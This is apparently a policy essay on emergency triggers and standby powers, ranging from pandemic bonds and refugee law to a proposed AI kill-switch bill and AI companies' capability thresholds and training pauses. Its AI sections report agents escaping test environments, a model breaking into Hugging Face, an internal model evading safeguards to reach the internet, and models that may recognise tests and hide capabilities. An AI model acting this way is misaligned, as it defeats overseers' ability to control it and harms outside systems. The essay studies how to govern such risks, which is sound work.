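Covid-19 met the case and death conditions easily. The outbreak reached the 12-week mark on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a news site on catastrophe bonds. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* identifies exponential growth in poor countries as the last condition met. Growth first met that condition on 31 March, but the calculation needed two weeks of data, and AIR Worldwide announced the result on 17 April. Ten days later the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and it finished transferring the money by 30 September.

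That was the maximum payout for a coronavirus, less than half of the $425 million total cover. The terms exposed all of the riskier $150 million class to coronaviruses but only a sixth of the $275 million class.

The Bank described the payment as coming early in the outbreak. In the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020), the evidence is that the poorest countries had 4,653 cases when the conditions were met, 0.62% of the world total. That percentage implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which was the count around 31 March, before the growth calculation was finished. By 24 April the poorest countries had 35,195. At that rate reported cases doubled roughly every eight days, so they about quadrupled during the 17 days it took to confirm that they were growing. (Some of the increase was better testing.)

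Discretion worked better this time. The Bank announced up to $14 billion of support on 3 March, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020). That was 45 days before the bonds were triggered, and about 70 times what they paid out. Discretion isn't always faster, since the facility was set up because discretionary support was slow in 2014. The bonds also weren't a bad bargain on paper, because donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums and the countries received nearly twice that. The Bank still let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

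The terms make more sense from the investors' point of view. They would have lost their money in a false alarm, but they lost nothing if a payment came late and left poor countries without help. When those who would lose out from a false alarm help write a trigger, it tends to suit them.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act counts as an emergency

Press accounts of the bill emphasise deaths and damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), for example, reports that officials could step in after a loss-of-control event or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The text is broader. The U.S. Congress bill lists four kinds of "covered incident", and any one of them is enough:

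- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

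The bill's examples of loss of control, none of which requires a death, include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights. The definition, read literally, could even cover a coding assistant that edits a file it was told to leave alone, if the setting is "high-stakes", a term the bill doesn't define. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which limits the harm from a trivial finding, but a hostile official could easily find an incident at any large AI company.

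The bill is much narrower about timing. Before ordering anything, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so even a convincing test result showing that a model could break into a well-defended power company wouldn't be enough. The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test, since finding such behaviour is the purpose of testing. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a company lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers that incident, which the bill's sponsors cite. One added sentence could prevent this. The drafters may not have considered a test that affects outside systems, because the printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

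Elsewhere the bill would allow action earlier, when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. That standard applies to the milder measures companies might have to prepare, such as slowing a model down, but the emergency power doesn't use those words. American cybersecurity officials already have a scale with a similar standard. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that its highest level, "black", covers an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives, so officials needn't wait for the damage.

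### Thresholds based on computing power

Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power the run will use, so computing power is the earliest trigger available and one of the hardest to dispute. But it measures what goes into a model, and the relation between that and what the model can do keeps changing.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model as capable as one at today's threshold would then need only a ninth of the computation in two years and 1/81 in four, so the threshold would miss it. If companies also triple the size of their training runs every year, the threshold will flag more and more models that nobody considers alarming.

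Someone therefore has to keep updating the trigger, and legislators don't always want to delegate that. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lost a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covers, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee analysis. Instead, a state agency sends the legislature annual recommendations, so each update must go through the slow legislative process that a trigger was supposed to avoid.

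Computing power works better as a reason to examine a model closely than as a reason to stop it. Under the European Union's code of practice, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, companies run lighter evaluations when a model reaches set points in training compute, development or user access. A false alarm then means a few days of testing. The code also calls for companies to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their own models will reach it, which gives officials some time to prepare.

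### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Company safety policies mostly use capability triggers, which require certain safeguards once a model has a certain ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also applies should the company "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

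On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that conclusion uncertain. The filing is compatible with the assessment because it concerns the company's direction rather than a single model.

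There was a good reason to let expectations count, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

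The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't disclose how much acceleration the company expects, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, AI systems that search those logs for trouble, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than its outside bug hunters do. It also calls for public reports on all this, with at least one external reviewer. Anthropic must delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second condition is hard to meet because OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a separate decision.

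Earlier versions went further. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they set the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in front. That may be right, but the change shows that a company can rewrite its trigger as it gets close to meeting the original one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the research threshold among the things changed since the previous report.

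Even a sincere company has a reason to set its threshold too high. Suppose it bears all of *C*, the revenue lost to a needless pause, but only a tenth of *B*, because most victims of a disaster would be outside the company. With the earlier numbers, its threshold for pausing is 50/58, or 86%, while the right threshold for society is 38%.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

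"Cannot rule out" is a low probability threshold, but a reasonable one, because tightening security sacrifices far less than abandoning a model. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is reasonable here because mistakenly pausing one job does little damage.

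OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release, against both criminals and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI itself judged these safeguards sufficient. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and restricted the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

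AISI concluded on 1 December that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is valuable outside evidence that OpenAI had not raised a false alarm. But the finding came almost three months after the release and imposed no new duty on the company.

The threshold also missed harm that models rated below it had already done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had rated every earlier model below Critical. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks because of the breach, not the rating. The earlier models did harm because OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for testing and the containment failed.

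### Whether harm comes early enough

Triggers based on harm have one great advantage, which is that few people will dispute ten deaths. Whether they leave enough time depends on how the harm grows. If it doubles every *d* days, the time between a trigger at *H* deaths and a disaster of *D* deaths is

*d* × log₂(*D*/*H*).

Deaths must double about ten times to rise from ten to 10,000. If they double weekly, officials have about ten weeks to act, and a trigger based on harm might work quite well. If they double daily, officials have about ten days, and the Kill Switch Act would give the company 15 days just to report the incident. At that rate, lowering the trigger from ten deaths to one would give officials only about three more days, while requiring reports within one day would give them up to 14, so faster reporting is the better amendment.

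Some harms don't grow in this way. An attack that shuts down a power grid may do most of its damage at once, and people infected with an engineered pathogen could spread it for days before anyone died. Investigators would also have to establish that an AI system was responsible. For such harms, a trigger based on deaths mainly helps prevent a second disaster.

Test results, near misses and a company's own forecasts can give earlier signals, but they are easier to dispute and sometimes to fake. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. Given the action threshold, such signals seem suited to actions with a small *C*. Congress could let the secretary order the gentler measures for a few days at a time on evidence of a credible risk, and still require that an incident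 "has occurred" before a full shutdown. Officials would slow down some harmless models, but they could also act on a model like Astra before it had hurt anyone.

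## Why leaders hesitate to use powers they have

Even when a well-designed trigger is met, a minister still has to act. In the standby office example, leaders used the office in only half of real emergencies, and unclear signals explain only part of that. Leaders have also left powers unused when hardly anyone disputed that there was an emergency. The reasons and remedies differ from case to case.

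### Blame, and benefits nobody sees

On Saturday evening, 27 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina was a day and a half from New Orleans and Mayor Ray Nagin had only asked residents to leave. The *Times-Picayune* reported that he hesitated to order an evacuation because the city might be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. He gave the order on Sunday morning. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2006 that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but ordered the evacuation only 19 hours before, and that the incomplete evacuation led to preventable deaths. The hotels' losses were easy to foresee and their owners would have known whom to sue, whereas nobody could have named the people an earlier order would save.

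Officials who do act can lose their jobs if the danger never comes. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. It stopped in December, after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis, and the next administration removed David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had pressed for the programme. One of the main criticisms in Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review for the government was that officials had decided more than they needed to. They could have kept the option of vaccinating people by making the vaccine, then waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone.

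A variation on the action threshold shows what blame does to a decision. Let *M* be the blame a leader gets for failing to stop a disaster and *F* the blame for a false alarm. Let *s* be the chance that, after a successful action, the public accepts that the danger was real. If the public doesn't accept it, the leader gets *F* even though the action worked. A leader who only wants to avoid blame acts when the probability of danger is above

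*F*/(*M* + *sF*).

With *M* at 80 and *F* at 50, the threshold is 38% if the public always recognises a success, as in the earlier example, and 62.5% if it never does. If the leader can also shift half the blame for a disaster onto someone else, *M* falls to 40 and the threshold rises to 125%, so no evidence is enough.

### A refugee law that waited 21 years

The European Union adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in 2001, after the wars in Yugoslavia. It lets governments give a whole group of displaced people residence, work and healthcare without judging each asylum claim. According to the European Commission's *Study on the Temporary Protection Directive* (2016), to activate it, the Commission must make a proposal and national ministers in the Council must vote that a "mass influx" exists.

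Italy and Malta asked for the EU's Temporary Protection Directive to be activated in 2011, but the other ministers refused, saying the conditions weren't met. They may have been right, since only about 55,000 people reached the Italian island of Lampedusa in eight months. The inaction of 2015 is much harder to defend, because nearly a million people arrived by sea that year and more than 4,000 died trying. Yet the Commission didn't propose activating the Directive. *Waste of paper or useful tool?* (Gluns and Wessels) notes that even Germany, which admitted more people than almost any other member, never tried to trigger it. In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the Directive.

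Ministers unanimously activated the Directive on 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine. This speed discredits several explanations for the long delay. The legal scholar Meltem İneli Ciğer had earlier given six, including a vague definition of mass influx, a cumbersome procedure, and the difficulty of winning a vote when an influx affects only a few countries. None of these obstacles had changed. By 5 March most of the refugees were in Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania, so the EU's voting rules required at least 11 less affected governments to agree, and all the less affected governments did. İneli Ciğer now thinks her six reasons amounted to a lack of political will.

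Genç and Şirin Öner, in *Why not Activated?*, conclude that governments lacked the will to use the Directive because their real concern was its measures for sharing the burden. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) add that some governments thought the rights too costly or feared attracting more migrants, and that the EU had easier substitutes, such as emergency funding. In 2016 the EU also agreed to allocate €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, which promised in return to stop people from crossing to Greece.

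Most of these alternatives were missing in 2022. Ukrainians could enter without a visa, there was no transit country to make a deal with, and asylum offices would soon have had more applications than they could process. Sympathy mattered too. Bulgaria's prime minister said of the refugees that "these people are Europeans", and İneli Ciğer sees a double standard. One activation can't show which factor mattered most, but it suggests that a government may use a prepared power only when it has no alternatives left.

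PISM's *EU Weighs Lessons of the Temporary Protection Directive* (2022), from a Polish research institute, found that using the Directive sped up help and kept national asylum systems from overloading. Reuters' *EU Commission proposes extending temporary protection for Ukrainians to March 2027* (2025) put the number of people covered at more than 4.25 million. Ending the protection has been difficult. The Directive provided for up to three years, but after an extension in July 2026 the protection will run until March 2028, according to European Movement Ireland. İneli Ciger (2025) had already warned that even five years would undermine its temporary nature. Governments that expect a temporary measure to become permanent have a reason not to start it.

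### An emergency law with too many conditions

The emergency part of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations on almost any subject if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. Parliament can amend the regulations, which lapse after seven days unless it approves them and after 30 days in any case. In March 2020 ministers used the Public Health Act 1984 and the new Coronavirus Act instead.

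Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister in charge of Commons business, said the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 was unavailable because the government had known about the virus early enough to pass a new law. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought the Act did fit and that ministers avoided it because it imposed stricter scrutiny. A Commons committee suggested in September 2020 that the Act could have served as a stopgap while MPs examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. A government review in 2022 nevertheless found that the Act was still meeting its objectives.

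Leaving this power unused didn't delay the lockdown, but it took some control away from Parliament. Strict safeguards on one power can therefore backfire if a government has another power with weaker safeguards, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic also showed.

### Buffers that banks would not touch

After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules known as Basel III required banks to build up extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks were supposed to draw on this buffer in a downturn so that they could keep lending. A bank that does so can still operate but faces limits on dividends and bonuses. In March 2020, supervisors in many countries encouraged banks to use their buffers, but very few did.

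Banks worried about the limits on dividends and didn't know how soon they would have to rebuild the buffer. They also feared that investors and rating agencies would see whichever bank used it first as the weakest. The Basel Committee, which writes the rules, reviewed the episode in 2021 and found that most banks had stayed well above their buffers, partly because government support kept losses low. Much of the non-use was therefore harmless. But Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank found in loan records that banks with little room above their buffers lent less than other banks, and that firms depending on them cut jobs.

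Regulators can remove the stigma by lowering a buffer for every bank at once. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut a separate countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero for all British banks, so no bank had to go first. In 2022 the Basel Committee supported keeping that buffer above zero in normal times, which gives regulators room to cut it later.

### When an unused power has worked

In the summer of 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. They demanded higher interest, which made default more likely. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the currency. On 6 September the bank announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's short-term bonds if the country accepted a European rescue programme.

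The bank never bought any bonds under this scheme. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from more than 7.5% in late July to a little over 5% at the end of the year. The economists Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimate that the announcements alone lowered two-year rates in Spain and Italy by about two percentage points. The promise worked because the danger came largely from what investors expected.

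An unused power can deter only if the danger depends on the actions of people who expect leaders to use it. One can therefore distinguish deterrence from paralysis by asking whose behaviour the power could change and whether the danger arrived anyway.

| Unused power | Whom could it influence? | Did the danger arrive? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| European bond-buying, 2012 | Investors | No, borrowing costs fell after the announcement | Deterrence |
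| Temporary Protection Directive, 2015 | Hardly anyone fleeing a war | Yes | Paralysis |
| Civil Contingencies Act, 2020 | Nobody, since a virus has no expectations | Yes, and ministers used other laws | Substitution |
| Bank capital buffers, 2020 | Investors and depositors | Partly, but state support limited losses | Some paralysis |

A power to shut down AI models could deter carelessness, because companies can take more care to avoid a shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety test saves a company $5 million and a shutdown would cost it $40 million. Skipping the test loses money on average only if the chance of a shutdown is above 12.5%, so a government known to hesitate would lose this deterrent effect. Years without a shutdown are a good sign if companies test more carefully after the power becomes law, but if serious incidents continue and no order follows, the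 power isn't working as a deterrent.

### What Anthropic's six weeks achieved

Every AI company can already stop its own training, but fear of acting alone is a strong reason not to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down by itself.

Until November, the known pauses followed incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, and that OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security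 safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Anthropic's decision of 30 November was different because no incident had forced it. The company moved pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It had first sold shares to the public 11 days before the decision, raising $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Competitive pressure evidently doesn't make restraint impossible, even for a company with new shareholders.

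Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. That is only about 6% of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues while the large training run is delayed.

Rivals also limit how much delay a company can achieve by halting its own work. If a company is *g* days ahead of its nearest rival and halts all its work for *D* days, the world reaches the same capabilities only min(*D*, *g*) days later, unless the rival slows down as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, so *g* is close to zero, and even a complete halt by only one of them would barely delay those capabilities.

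Anthropic's other new measure may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

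Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, even the 60-day wait he wants Congress to consider falls well short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near a cliff, but after seeing the 14-day figure, he thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

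A waiting period can also be useful for reasons other than delay. Whatever its rivals do, six more weeks of work could make Anthropic's next model safer and harder to steal. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period. In his November essay, Amodei claims more broadly that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and the shock of the incidents could just as well have caused the summer pauses at both companies.

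Amodei doesn't think one company's example is enough. Anthropic could take only one of the three steps in his September plan alone, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress need agreement across the industry, and then with other countries. Some of the industry agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

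### Making leaders more likely to act

When an action is the default, someone has to decide to stop it rather than to start it. The EU tried this with its limits on government deficits. In 2003, before the change, France and Germany escaped further steps towards sanctions because too few ministers would vote for them. Under rules in force since December 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. But when Spain and Portugal broke the limits in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero.

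Under the new default, the Commission hesitated instead of the ministers. A default for AI should therefore take effect after an event such as a failed test or a missed deadline, without anyone having to propose it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts works this way. Nolan reports that Anthropic has a system that automatically ends a task if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

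Graduated steps make the first decision easier. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and until the next day at 20%. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the system had worked as intended. Getting no credit for preventing harm also deters leaders less when the step is mild. If a step brings blame of only 2 when it looks needless and would avert blame of 30 if the threat is real, a leader who never gets credit for a success still acts when the probability of the threat is above about 7%.

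Drills can make an unfamiliar decision familiar. On 17 December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. They used the testing method from that exercise when Covid-19 reached the country in January, and regulators authorised the first commercial test on 4 February under an emergency procedure. The country had also learned from a MERS outbreak in 2015, so the drill doesn't fully explain the response. Drills for an AI emergency should include the minister who would sign the order, because training technical staff alone doesn't prepare anyone to make the decision.

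A duty to explain inaction makes it harder to avoid blame by doing nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't compel anyone to follow its advice. When the board addresses a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Recipients of all kinds adopt roughly four in five of the board's recommendations, although the board may avoid making ones it expects them to reject.

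An AI law could apply the same duty when government testers report that a model has reached a specified level of danger. The minister would have three days to order a mild measure or give a legislative committee written reasons for not doing so, in confidence if necessary. The duty suits measures that do little harm if the alarm is false. If it applied to full shutdowns, it might push nervous ministers into ordering too many of them.

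## How standby capacity decays and what it costs to keep

Standby capacity loses its usefulness over time, a process known as atrophy. By the time a minister is ready to sign an order, the office meant to carry it out may no longer be able to. People retire or take other jobs, equipment wears out or expires, and rules stop fitting the technology they cover. Legislators also cut budgets because nothing has happened.

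Budget cuts often do the most damage because they speed up every other kind of decay. They also tend to rest on weak evidence, since rare dangers produce long quiet periods even when they are well worth preparing for. If legislators think the yearly chance of an emergency is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, five quiet years lower the probability that the higher figure is right only from 50% to 48%.

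### How fast readiness falls

If a capacity loses a constant proportion of its usefulness and nobody maintains it, the share left after *t* years is

e^(−δ*t*),

where δ is the yearly decay rate.

| δ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 1% |

The model fits staff turnover fairly well. It fits a box of masks less well, because the masks are reliable until their expiry date and may not be afterwards.

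Most responses need several things to work at once, so their decay rates add up. Suppose an office loses staff at a rate of 0.15 a year, its equipment decays at 0.05 and its rules go out of date at 0.10, all independently. The combined rate is 0.30, so after five years the office as a whole is 22% ready, even though its staff, the weakest part, are at 47%.

A year's upkeep is worth paying for if it costs less than the chance of an emergency that year, times the chance that leaders use the capacity, times the loss avoided, times the fall in readiness that upkeep prevents. With a 2% chance of an emergency (about twice the yearly rate in the standby office example), a 50% chance of use, an avoided loss of $80 billion and a 22% fall in readiness in the first year (a decay rate of 0.25), the product is about $0.18 billion. That is slightly more than the office's upkeep of $0.15 billion a year,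 so the upkeep is worth paying for.

That comparison counts only one year's loss, but a team that leaves this year is still missing next year. If the government could replace the lost 22% a year later at its original cost, it would pay another $0.11 billion (22% of the $0.5 billion set-up cost), so upkeep would be worth up to $0.29 billion. If replacing it took ten years, the loss would recur each year and total about $1.8 billion before discounting. The true figure depends on how hard the capacity is to rebuild, which is usually the reason for keeping it on standby.

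### California's pandemic reserve

California began buying a large medical reserve in 2006 because of concern about bird flu. *California Pandemic Preparedness Defunding in 2011 Costing Lives a Decade Later* (Symon, 2020) lists 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators, 21,000 extra patient beds and three 200-bed mobile hospitals. The state dropped the programme in 2011 after running into a $26 billion deficit. One of the reporters who uncovered the story told the Center for Public Integrity that the reserve had cost more than $200 million to set up and that the cuts saved about $5.8 million a year.

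California's mobile hospitals alone had cost $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. The state cut the $1.7 million a year it spent to keep their supplies fresh and workers ready to set them up in under three days. State legislator Bonnie Lowenthal warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that neglected hospitals would be nearly useless in a disaster, because staff would first have to recalibrate the equipment and replace old medicines. In 2012 officials considered renting out two hospitals, accepting a set-up time of five to seven days, or shipping them all to Haiti. By March 2013 the head of the state's emergency medical agency had moved Southern California's only mobile hospital north to save money, and the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) quotes him as "scraping together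 funds". A bill to restore $2 million for upkeep passed the state Assembly and then stalled, its co-author recalls in CalMatters.

Some of the stockpile remained when Covid-19 arrived, though the state had given the ventilators away. The state released 21 million N95 masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*. Hospitals also used the tents from the mobile hospitals, which nearly doubled some emergency departments' space, according to an official quoted by ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for emergency planners.

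Given what legislators knew in 2011, keeping at least the ventilators looks like a better choice than the cut, even if upkeep would have cost more than $5.8 million a year. At a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic, spending $5.8 million a year breaks even if a maintained reserve would be worth $290 million more in a pandemic than a neglected one. That is about $7.50 for each Californian, which seems a low threshold. The real upkeep may have been higher, though. If a mask costs 60 cents and lasts five years, replacing 50 million of them adds $6 million a year and roughly doubles the break-even figure.

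### The masks nobody replaced

The federal government made a similar mistake, though it never decided to close anything. Its Strategic National Stockpile handed out 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and 5 million expired ones in early 2020. The country would need an estimated 3.5 billion masks in a severe pandemic. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020, and large deliveries were not due until the end of April, according to Fortune (2020).

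One-off emergency money had paid for the original masks, but replacements had to come out of an annual budget of about $600 million. A federal audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), found that this budget fell overall between 2010 and 2017. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the stockpile until 2018, and officials said they couldn't ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes. Meanwhile the stockpile's duties grew, because it had to store new drugs and vaccines that another agency bought for it and replace them when they expired. Each purchase therefore added to its holding costs for years.

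Officials gave priority to drugs that nobody could buy quickly. This was sensible in any single year, since masks were cheap and easy to find, but it failed when hospitals around the world all wanted masks at once.

The law required a yearly review of the stockpile's contents, but the last one before Covid-19 covered 2016. The expert body responsible did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while its parent agency reorganised. The warehouses, however, worked well, shipping about 90% of the relevant stock between 11 and 24 March 2020. An inspector who tested only the delivery system would therefore have reported that the stockpile was ready.

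### Vaccine factories and nuclear tests

Vaccine capacity can be worth many times its cost, but only if it works. After the 2009 pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid companies and a university to set up three sites that could switch to emergency production. *National Preparedness* (2014), a report by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, puts the contracts for these sites and a packaging network at nearly $440 million. One of the contracts, with Emergent BioSolutions, was worth $163 million over eight years. It gave HHS options to pay for readiness and "warm base maintenance" (HHS 2012).

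GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how the department gave the sites only small batches to make before Covid-19. It concluded that this underuse kept the sites from fully developing their manufacturing abilities and affected Covid-19 vaccine production. In early 2021 Emergent's Baltimore plant contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The department and Emergent ended their partnership later that year. The risk of making two vaccines in one plant also contributed, as did poor quality control, which a congressional investigation found. Still, a factory that has never run at full scale may have less capacity than its contract specifies, even before any decay.

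American nuclear weapons policy offers a better way to describe readiness, by how long it would take to act. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, President Bill Clinton told the Energy Department to stay able to resume them within two to three years. A 2017 plan from the department's nuclear agency gave separate times of 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and about 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

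A readiness target stated in months gives auditors something to check, though it doesn't prevent decay. In 2002 the US Energy Department's inspector general warned that the department might miss its target of being able to resume nuclear testing within two to three years, partly because experienced people were leaving. Weapons scientists have maintained some of the skills through underground experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. An AI testing body could publish similar readiness figures, such as how many days it needs to get 20 security-cleared specialists working on a new model.

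### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters give politicians a reason to pay for preparedness. They combined data on voting results, disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They analyzed changes within each county, controlling for nationwide swings, disaster damage and the previous vote there for the president's party.

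Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so slow results can't be the whole explanation. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

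Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The total assumes that preparations lose 6% of their value a year. At 25% a year, the same formula would give only about $4. The case for preparedness therefore depends a lot on what kind it is, because a flood wall lasts much longer than a trained team.

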